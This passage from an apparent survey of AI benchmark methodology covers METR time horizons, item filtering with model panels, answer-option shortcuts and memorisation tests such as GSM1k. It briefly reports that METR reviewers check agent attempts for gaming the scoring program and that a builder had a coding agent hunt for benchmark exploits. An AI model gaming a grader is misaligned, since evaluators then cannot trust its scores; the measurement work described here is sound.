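The selection result needs a test on other models, since it rests on only seven, and the item parameters were estimated using those same models' answers. The parameters are also uncertain, because each item's four values are estimated from only 12 right-or-wrong results. Strong models may fail an item because it is very hard or because it is broken, and it is hard to tell which from a dozen results. Zhou and colleagues interpret the low feasibility of TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond as a sign of vague or flawed questions. But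 across all eleven benchmarks, the feasibility ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the difficulty ranking, so some of these "infeasible" items may have been too hard for the models of the time. Finding out which items are flawed requires checking the questions and their answers.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Models of different generations often share no benchmark on which both score between the floor and the ceiling. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the S-shaped curve introduced earlier but treats each benchmark as a single item, with the model's score in place of the probability *P*.

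To see how the linking works, suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is also 0. A middle model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is about 2. It scores 27% on the harder one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty one unit above the model's capability, at about 3. A new model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at about 4. The new model is therefore about four units ahead of the old one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

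The middle model can link the two benchmarks on one scale only because neither of its scores is near 0% or 100%. If it had scored 98% on the easier benchmark, one more point would have raised its estimated capability by 0.7 units, compared with 0.04 units at 50%. For the same reason, a new benchmark on which every model tested scores 2% is hard to place on the scale. Its owners can place it more reliably by also running models that get middling scores on both it and older benchmarks.

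Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that combining many benchmarks in this way produces an index whose unit has no meaning outside the index. The method also assumes that a single ability scale is enough, an assumption that validity studies have examined.

### A check of FrontierMat

FrontierMat, a materials science benchmark from October 2026, shows these checks applied to current models. Chen and colleagues fixed its 330 problems and answers before running any model, so the results did not affect which problems they chose. They then used the results from five general-purpose models and their own adapted model to examine the problems.

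With so few models, they used the item-rest correlation, which is simpler than a fitted discrimination parameter. It measures how the models' scores on one item correlate with their scores on all the others. It is positive if models that do well on the other items tend to do well on this one. A negative value can indicate that the answer key is wrong or that the item tests a different skill. All six models got the same score on 153 of the problems, so the correlation couldn't be calculated for those. Among the other 177, 73% had a positive correlation, and the median was 0.36.

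More of the correlations were positive than the roughly half that pure noise would produce, so the problems as a group do distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The correlation for any single problem means little, because only six models were tested and all scored between 45% and 56% overall. Some of the roughly four dozen problems without a positive correlation may be faulty, but identifying them would require testing more models.

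Chen and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of the problems and ranked the five general-purpose models on each. GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of the samples, and both it and GPT-6-Sol finished ahead of the other three in 94%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a direct test could not separate the two GPT-6 models, because losing first place in 3% of samples corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of roughly 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

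The top score of 53.7% can make the difficulties look better spread than they are. All five general-purpose models gave the exact answer to 105 problems, and none of them did so for another 129. Exact answers therefore distinguish between these models on only the remaining 96 problems. Partial credit adds some information, because a response that omits correct options but includes no wrong ones scores half a point.

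On 81 of the 129 unsolved problems, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues conclude from the errors that models tend to endorse what is plausible rather than what the experiment found. A wrong or incomplete answer key would also produce this agreement. Experts reviewed every problem, but the keys come from published or partner studies, which can be wrong. An audit could sensibly start with those 81 problems, since a stronger model will score higher on them only if the keys are right.

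Item difficulty can also come from the answer format. Chen and colleagues labelled 130 problems "cross-scale" because they require reasoning from, say, the structure of a fibre to the strength of a component. In a comparison that matched problems by format and by how they were built, the five models averaged 8.7 points lower on the cross-scale problems than on the others. Without matching, GPT-6-Astra scored higher on the cross-scale problems (66.3%, against 45.5% on the rest), but more of them had a single correct answer.

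The adapted model, which has 35 billion parameters but only 3 billion active at a time, scored 55.4% on FrontierMat, level with GPT-6-Astra. Chen and colleagues had trained it on materials papers and exercises, but not on any FrontierMat problems. It also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two other materials benchmarks, while its average on six general benchmarks hardly changed. The training seems to have taught it real materials science, but its FrontierMat score does not make it a frontier model in general.

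Some of the adapted model's 18.7-point gain may also come from answering more cautiously. On problems with several correct options, adding one wrong option reduces the score to zero, while leaving out a correct option loses only half a point. The adapted model picked every correct option plus at least one wrong one on 5% of these problems, compared with 19% for GPT-6-Astra and 35% to 49% for the other general-purpose models. About five-sixths of the gain came from these problems, and the model's training data included exercises in the same format. Reporting exact matches separately from partial credit would show how much of the gain depends on the scoring rule.

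### METR's scale of human task length

METR's scale measures ability in human working time, a unit that is meaningful on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

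The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience first attempt most tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check for attempts that gamed the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model *j* to its successes and failures:

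$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j\log_2 t$$

Here *t* is the human time, and *p* is the model's probability of success. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, this is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 50% horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half, is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 3 and β is 0.5, with time in minutes, this horizon is 64 minutes. The same curve predicts 38% success on tasks twice as long, and its 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes.

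A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas METR's curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent. Estimating a horizon precisely therefore requires many different tasks rather than more attempts at each.

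Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance over all tasks of that length. Both give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the average over all tasks gives a shorter one, because unusually hard tasks lower the average more than unusually easy ones raise it.

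The assumed shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### The ceiling of the task suite

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. The added long tasks gave the fit more results near the model's own level, where each task provides the most information.

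Some estimates changed much more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and noise in the runs, and less to a change of software. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Changing the tasks shifted the estimates for old and new models by different amounts, so comparisons over time need estimates from the same suite.

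In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the top of the new suite. This is why its 95% interval was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

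METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs. When a sample includes few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until a task length well beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Those took about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is an extrapolation. The lower end is better supported because the suite had many more short and medium tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

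A suite with more headroom can measure the same model more precisely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that is also part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at 37.7 hours, with an interval of 21.6 to 62.4 hours. The upper bound is about three times the lower one, compared with twelve times in METR's estimate. GPT-4's horizon was 24 minutes, compared with less than four minutes on METR's revised suite. The length of a model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of task, although horizons grow at a similar pace on both suites.

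### Errors in human times

Human time is only a proxy for difficulty, and often a rough one for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and used estimates for the rest. Errors in these times flatten the fitted curve, and for a model that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A research note by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

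Other errors instead make the horizons too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect it. The evidence for the trend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon.

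Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the task's length in human time. Overall, longer tasks were clearly harder, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Accounting for this flat stretch improved predictions on task families left out of the fit, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

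Surprisingly, METR's published horizons were almost identical to the abilities in this fit after simple rescaling. The chart can therefore rank models and show roughly how far apart they are, even where its values in minutes or hours are wrong. Outside software, task length may be a poor guide to difficulty. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, human time and AI success were only weakly related. A designer who wants to use human time, or any other outside measure, as a difficulty scale can make the same comparison first.

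### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's next revision appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6-Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is more than twice the 16 hours above which METR had called its earlier measurements unreliable.

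Longer tasks raise the ceiling only if they are also harder. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Cotra suspects that most months-long projects are closer to such a collection than they look. If so, she thinks an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the roughly linear relation between length and difficulty to continue beyond the current range. If the relation flattens again, time horizons could grow very quickly with little gain in ability.

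The open-ended tasks are harder in another way, because they require judgment and no program can check the answers. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models that are becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. They judged by METR's own needs, so a design they rejected might still suit a simpler purpose.

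## Experiments on keeping only the questions that current models fail

It is hard to predict which tasks the best models will fail, so many benchmark builders collect a large pool of candidate items, run a few current models on them, and drop the items those models solve. This method, called model-based filtering, is an easy way to make models score low on a new benchmark at release. Some of the resulting difficulty is real, but the rest comes from chance, faulty items, or weaknesses peculiar to the models used for filtering.

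### The case for low scores at launch

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, argues for very low scores in his guide *How to Build Good Benchmarks*. In a passage quoted in Chen's *State of Benchmarks*, Press says builders should think of benchmarks with systems "achieving -200% at launch" and find questions "so hard that even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero". Accuracy can't be negative, so the −200% represents a safety margin, with models needing several rounds of improvement before they solve anything.

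The main reason for wanting such a margin is that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that models saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE so fast that researchers stopped using them. Konwinski (2024) adds in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests* that a benchmark on which the best models score very poorly directs research towards what they lack, much as a programmer learns what to fix from a failing software test. Press (2026) also uses low scores to answer a common objection to SWE-bench and a newer benchmark, ProgramBench, that models have already seen the public data behind them. Press replies that if models had memorised the answers, their first scores would not have been near 0%.

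That reply fails if the builders filtered the items with the same models, because the low score then results from the selection and is not evidence about memorisation.

Low scores can still separate models, as long as they aren't all zero. When Konwinski wrote, the best entry on SWE-bench had solved 12.5% of the tasks and the next best 3.8%. On 2,294 tasks, that gap is about eleven standard errors, so the benchmark clearly separated the two entries. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a command-line program from a little documentation and access to the running original. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks John Yang ProgramBench*, every frontier model had a pass rate of 0% when the benchmark launched in 2026, and a GPT model first scored above zero the following week. Until then, the pass rate could not rank the models.

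A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that ProgramBench's tasks can't be solved as posed, because the grader runs generated tests that the model never sees. The GPT model's success is evidence that at least one task can be solved, but the others may still be impossible.

### Goel's reply

Shashwat Goel (2026), a researcher who also builds datasets, replied to Press in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*. Goel thinks builders should aim for low scores after people have tried hard to raise them, rather than low scores at launch. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will tune prompts and harnesses for it and train on similar tasks. They will find the easiest way to raise the score, which may not require improving the ability the benchmark is named after.

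Goel suggests that builders imagine a model trained on many items like theirs until it scores 90%, then ask what it would still be unable to do. Builders can also try optimising against their benchmark before release, by tuning a harness, training a small model on similar items and reading its outputs, or asking a coding agent to look for exploits. Goel had OpenAI's Codex look for exploits on one project and then redesigned the whole evaluation.

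One objection is that a shortcut does no harm if current models don't use it. Goel answers that this holds only at launch, because the benchmark will later be used to measure progress and compare training methods, and by then some models may use the shortcut more than others. Another objection is that builders may want to measure a model without special prompting. Goel answers that a benchmark was never hard if a few lines of prompting can saturate it, because a developer can train the effect of a good prompt into the model.

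Goel and Press disagree less than they seem to. Goel does not object to hard benchmarks and notes that Press's guide also warns about unintended shortcuts, though only in a section of extra guidelines that readers tend to overlook. They disagree about whether a builder should try to lower the launch score or the score under optimisation. The choice matters because filtering can lower the launch score without making the tasks any harder. A low score under optimisation is much harder to fake, but it takes more resources to obtain and can only show that the builder's own attempts failed. Neither score shows that a benchmark separates models.

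### What a filter selects

Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 equally hard items with probability 0.7. In one run it fails about 300 of them, and a builder publishes those 300 as a benchmark. The model's score at launch is 0%. If someone runs the same model again, it still has a 0.7 chance of solving each item, so it scores about 70%. The increase looks like progress, but neither the model nor the items have changed.

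Goel uses the same arithmetic for a new model, and points out that it then assumes the two models' errors are unrelated, which they are not in practice. Items also differ in difficulty. If the model solves item *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the item survives a one-run filter with probability 1 − *pᵢ*, and the expected score on a rerun is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The result is zero only if the model always solves or always fails each item. Agents are much less consistent than that. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified failed 65.6% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 47.1% on all five attempts. If a benchmark builder had kept only the tasks this agent failed on a single attempt, it could have solved more than a quarter of them within five tries.

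Filtering can also create a gap between equally able models. Two models that both score 70% might disagree on 21% of the items, a typical amount according to Wang's estimates. Only the first model would succeed on 10.5% of the items, and only the second on another 10.5%. On a benchmark made of the first model's failures, which are 30% of the pool, the first model would score 0% and the second 35%.

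Faulty items are the other problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items, or 5%, have a wrong answer key, and the model solves 70% of the remaining 950. It fails 285 sound items and, because its correct answers don't match the keys, nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Faulty items then make up 50 of the 335 survivors, or about 15%, and an honest model can't score much above 85%. In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model solves a share *p* of the sound items, the faulty share of the kept set is

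$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}$$

If the filter model solves 90% of the sound items, the share of flawed items among those kept rises to 34%. Better filter models therefore leave a higher proportion of flawed items, unless somebody checks the ones that remain. Wei describes the end point of this process with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Wei stopped using the dataset once a GPT-4 answer marked wrong was more likely to reflect an error in the answer key than a mistake by the model.

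Running the filter model several times helps remove questions that it failed by chance, but not questions with wrong answer keys. The table shows a more realistic pool of 1,000 questions. The model always solves 570, never solves 190, and has an even chance of solving another 190. The remaining 50 have wrong answer keys.

| Rule | Items kept | Even-chance items among them | Wrong keys among them | Score on a fresh run |
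|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep items failed in one run | 335 | 95 | 15% | 14% |
| Keep items failed in all of three runs | 264 | 24 | 19% | 5% |
| Keep items failed in all of five runs | 246 | 6 | 20% | 1% |
| Drop only items solved in all of five runs | 424 | 184 | 12% | 22% |

Requiring more failures before keeping a question makes the low launch score genuine, since a fresh run gives nearly the same result. But it also raises the share of faulty questions and removes almost all the questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly. According to item response theory, those questions are the most informative about models of that ability. The last rule keeps them, but the launch score is then higher, at 22%.

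### Filtering with a panel of models

Benchmark builders often use several models to filter questions. MMLU-Pro's builders dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. One condition for including a task in BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of a programming benchmark, was that fewer than half of a panel of models solved it. Li studied how this kind of filtering affects the models used to do it.

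A model on the filtering panel can't benefit from its influence on which questions are kept if it is scored on the same answers used to filter them. Suppose the panel has four models and a question is kept if fewer than half of them solve it. The fourth model's answer affects the outcome only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. The question is then kept if the fourth model fails and removed if it succeeds, so the model's answers can only keep questions it failed and remove questions it solved.

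To measure the loss, Li compares the set that the panel keeps with member *m* voting to the set it keeps with an outside model in *m*'s seat. Let *s* be *m*'s score on the second set, *N* the number of items in the first, *e* the number of items that stay only if *m* votes, and *l* the number that stay only if the outsider votes. Then *m* loses

$$\frac{e\,s + l\,(1-s)}{N}$$

which can't be negative. For example, if *m* solves 30 of 100 items on the outsider's set, and its own vote would add 5 items it fails and remove 5 it solves, its score falls from 30% to 25%.

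Li estimated this penalty from archived results by applying the published rules to random panels. To account for the effect of any change to the panel, Li measured how much higher a member scored when an outside model replaced it than when the same model replaced another member.

| | Panel of 8 | Largest panel tested |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

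On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, because a single vote decides fewer items in a large panel. On MMLU, it shrank more slowly as the panel grew. With eight models, the penalty on both benchmarks was larger than the 3-point gap that often separates neighbouring frontier models.

Fresh answers reduced the penalty but didn't remove it. BigCodeBench gives each task in two prompt formats, detailed and short. When panels of eight voted using their answers to the detailed prompts, members lost 4.05 points on those answers but only 1.24 on their answers to the short prompts. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, the penalty on the format not used for voting was about a third of the penalty on the format used. The remaining third presumably reflects lasting weaknesses, which carry over between formats. The experiment wasn't a true rerun, because the prompt wording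 also changed.

Choosing items by panel vote can also lower the scores of models related to the voters. Li compared panels of eight in which four models came from one line, such as Qwen or Mistral, with panels in which only one did. On the items chosen by the concentrated panel, models from that line that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was detectable for six of the seven lines, but it was under one point for all of them. Larger panels don't reliably remove it, since a large random panel contains more models from the same line.

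### The order of models on MMLU-Pro's questions

These penalties would matter less if they didn't change the ranking. Li examined the 6,580 of the original 14,042 MMLU questions that reappear with the same text in MMLU-Pro. Five of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro had older runs on MMLU. The change in score from all questions to the retained ones was, on average, 1.68 points worse for these five than for outside models of similar accuracy. The differences ranged from a penalty of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.06 for Yi-6B.

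Among the 75 systems unrelated to the filter models, 261 of 2,775 pairs had a different order on the retained questions than on the full set. Random subsets of the same size changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs. Most of the changes from filtering involved weak systems. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set got 24% to 27% on the retained questions, which is what guessing yields, so chance decided their order. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with random subsets.

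Models derived from the filter models did less well. After adding 79 of them, Li found 36 reversals too large for sampling error to explain. In every one, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, a family that accounted for four of the panel's eight votes. Li can't attribute the reversals to the panel alone, because MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering and the release doesn't show which questions each step removed. In coding, BigCodeBench-Hard reordered its models about as often as a random subset of the same size would, and produced no reversal too large for sampling error to explain.

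A majority-vote filter mostly preserved the order of capable models unrelated to those on the panel, which is fairly reassuring for a designer interested in the frontier. Li describes an earlier experiment with worse results, in which Phang and colleagues filtered language-inference and question-answering sets against one model at a time in 2021. The order of the other models depended on which model had done the filtering, and a model ranked lower when its own pretrained base was the filter.

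### A filter built with one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether a filter that works against one model also works against a stronger one. It used an official bank of 11,990 four-option questions for Ukrainian judicial candidates. Ovcharov wanted to remove the questions that a model could answer from the options alone, for instance because only one option reads like real law.

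Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options of each item eight times, in random orders and without the question. Haiku picked the right option 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and got 1,419 items right in all eight attempts, where chance would produce fewer than one. Ovcharov then dropped every item that Haiku got right at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, which is below chance, so judged by Haiku alone, the options no longer gave away the answers. But GPT-5.6, which Ovcharov had not used for filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the questions.

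Some models score above chance only because they favour one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the items, and A was correct for 29% of them, so it scored 29.2% without using the content of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position preference alone and subtracted it from the model's actual score.

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Excess over its position habit |
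|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | +24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | +10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | +0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | −4.3 points |

All the other models tested had an excess of 3.1 points or less. Ovcharov found no sign that the large excesses came from memory of the published bank. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could sometimes reproduce a wrong option that was hidden from them, but when they answered without the question, they did no better on those items than on the rest. That test did not include GPT-5.6.

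Other models could also answer many of the rejected items without the question. On a sample of these items, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79%. GPT-5.6 scored 79%, so filtering reduced its use of the options but did not remove most of it. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B, the filter was least effective against the model whose choices were least like Haiku's. Among models that read the options, resemblance to Haiku was only moderately associated with loss of points.

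When the models saw the questions, filtering seemed to make the benchmark better at separating them. GPT-5.6 scored 96.0% on the sample of rejected items and 95.8% on the retained ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.5% and 74.0%, so the gap grew from 5.5 points to 21.8. But GPT-5.6 gets half of the retained items right without seeing their questions, and Sonnet gets a third, so part of the wider gap may come from reading the options rather than from knowing the law. The data don't show how large that part is.

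Replacing the wrong options instead of dropping items didn't work either. When Ovcharov used correct answers from other questions as the wrong options, Sonnet's score without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is so far below chance that a model could score above chance by avoiding whichever option looked best.

The experiment used only one question bank and one filter model, and Ovcharov doesn't claim that every filter fails against every stronger model. But a new benchmark has to test stronger models from the day it appears, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that a filter will work against them. Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several vendors and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

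### When filtering is defensible

Filtering does little harm when it removes only items that every current model consistently solves, since these cost money to run and can't distinguish between those models. Dropping items because one strong model happened to solve them once is harder to justify, as is advertising the resulting 0% as a finding about what AI can't do. Goel worries that if most builders do this, scores will rise faster than abilities and people will stop believing in large improvements. The simplest safeguard is to rerun every model on the final set and report only the new scores.

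The filter models should be left out of the ranking or listed separately with a note. Li describes a stricter design by Zheng and Yang, who chose items using models from half the developers and scored only models from the other half. This design is hard to use for a frontier benchmark because there are few leading developers and readers want to see all of them compared. Successors of the filter models will also join the ranking later. Using filter models from several model families reduces the disadvantage to any one family, though Li did not test whether this improves the ranking. Li also asks builders to publish the list of filter models, the voting rule and each model's result on each item, so that others can check which models were disadvantaged.

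Builders also need to know why the remaining questions are hard. Goel advises them to work out how the kept questions differ from the dropped ones and whether that difference is the ability they meant to measure, since later progress on the benchmark will mostly be progress on that difference. Humanity's Last Exam also used models to screen candidate questions, then had experts review the ones that remained. This review is needed because filtering raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. The experts should concentrate on questions that every model fails, where wrong keys and unfair tests are most common.

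Hard coding tasks need the same checks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems than SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after its own analysis found flaws in the benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to build such benchmarks, and notes that current models can help inspect prompts, tests and solutions for faults. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified check for details that the task description omits, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models were more likely to pass them if they had seen the problems in training. If a faulty item survives a filter because no model can solve it honestly, a later model may pass it by having memorised the answer.

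## Experiments on memorised answers, shortcuts and training for the test

A model can score higher without being more capable by memorising the answer to a faulty item or by using a shortcut, such as a clue in the answer options. Its developer can also train it on tasks so similar to the test that it learns little else, or test many versions of the model and publish only the luckiest score.

These effects don't always change which model comes first. If models A and B would honestly score $t_A$ and $t_B$, and the effects add $i_A$ and $i_B$, the published gap is

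$$(t_A - t_B) + (i_A - i_B)$$

When comparing models, the difference in how much their scores are inflated matters more than the size of the inflation. If two models both gain ten points, the gap between them stays the same unless the better one reaches the maximum score. But if their scores are close, three extra points for only one of them can reverse their order.

### Memorised items

One way to measure memorisation is to write a second test that matches the first and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators at the data company Scale AI wrote new problems, each with a specified number of solution steps, without help from language models. Other annotators solved the problems without seeing the intended answers,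 and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. After more checks, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained and became GSM1k.

A drop in score indicates memorisation only if the two tests are equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two old models, chosen because GSM8K could not have been in their training data, scored about the same on both tests.

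Among the 2024 models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, so memorisation had made some weaker models look closer to the frontier than they were. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the frontier models had also seen GSM8K but could solve new problems anyway. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that its developer is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

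Controlled training can show cause and effect more directly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses results from Hubble, a set of paired models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same training, except that one also saw benchmark items a known number of times. That model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of exposures.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One version, trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks. A second, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of the six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. The third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, had the highest average, 61.2%, but contamination put the second version ahead of it on GPQA Diamond and one mathematics set.

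In tests of more recent models, memory also affects scores, but not always the ranking. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with tasks of identical structure about invented ones. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented versions. The models rarely gave real-world answers to the invented tasks, so familiar material seems to help them reason as well as recall. *RepoReasoner* (2026) reports that every model tested became worse at predicting a program's output when the code was rewritten without changing its logic.

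*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to continue well-known riddles from the first 40% of each riddle's text. The models that reproduced more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Memory may have widened the best models' lead here, whereas it had narrowed their lead on GSM8K. The correlation can't show how much of the lead came from memory, since stronger models may be better at both recall and reasoning.

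Two other studies found less reason to doubt the ranking. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics exam did better on it than their scores on an older test predicted. Across 90 models, they did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), which does not rule out modest contamination. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of biological experiments. Scores were lower on the newest experiments, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on highly cited ones, which its training data probably discussed more often. Frontier models still led on the newest experiments, so memorisation may have raised their scores without being the reason they led.

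### Answers without the question or the image

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of questions about images, with up to ten options each. Its builders removed questions that text-only models could answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still learn to answer the remaining questions from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question or the image, then tested it on other items. For benchmarks without a training set, they trained the model on half the test items and scored it on the other half.

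| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

The correct answer is easier to pick out from the options alone in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options per question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and machine-written options seem to be easy to tell from correct ones. The MMMU-Pro figure may be somewhat too high, because the benchmark presents the same questions in two formats and Chandak and colleagues pooled them. If one copy of a question fell in the training half and the other in the test half, the model could have remembered the answer.

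These scores show what a model could learn to exploit, which may be more than current models do. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as released, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six visual benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the scores they had with images, and they often described in detail images they had not been given.

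That percentage includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% on a four-option test with images and 25% by guessing without them keeps half its score, even though it has learned nothing from the text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows a similar problem with a rule that flags a question if any of five models answers it correctly without the image. The rule flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have flagged 70%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, and the rule flagged 17.5% of those.

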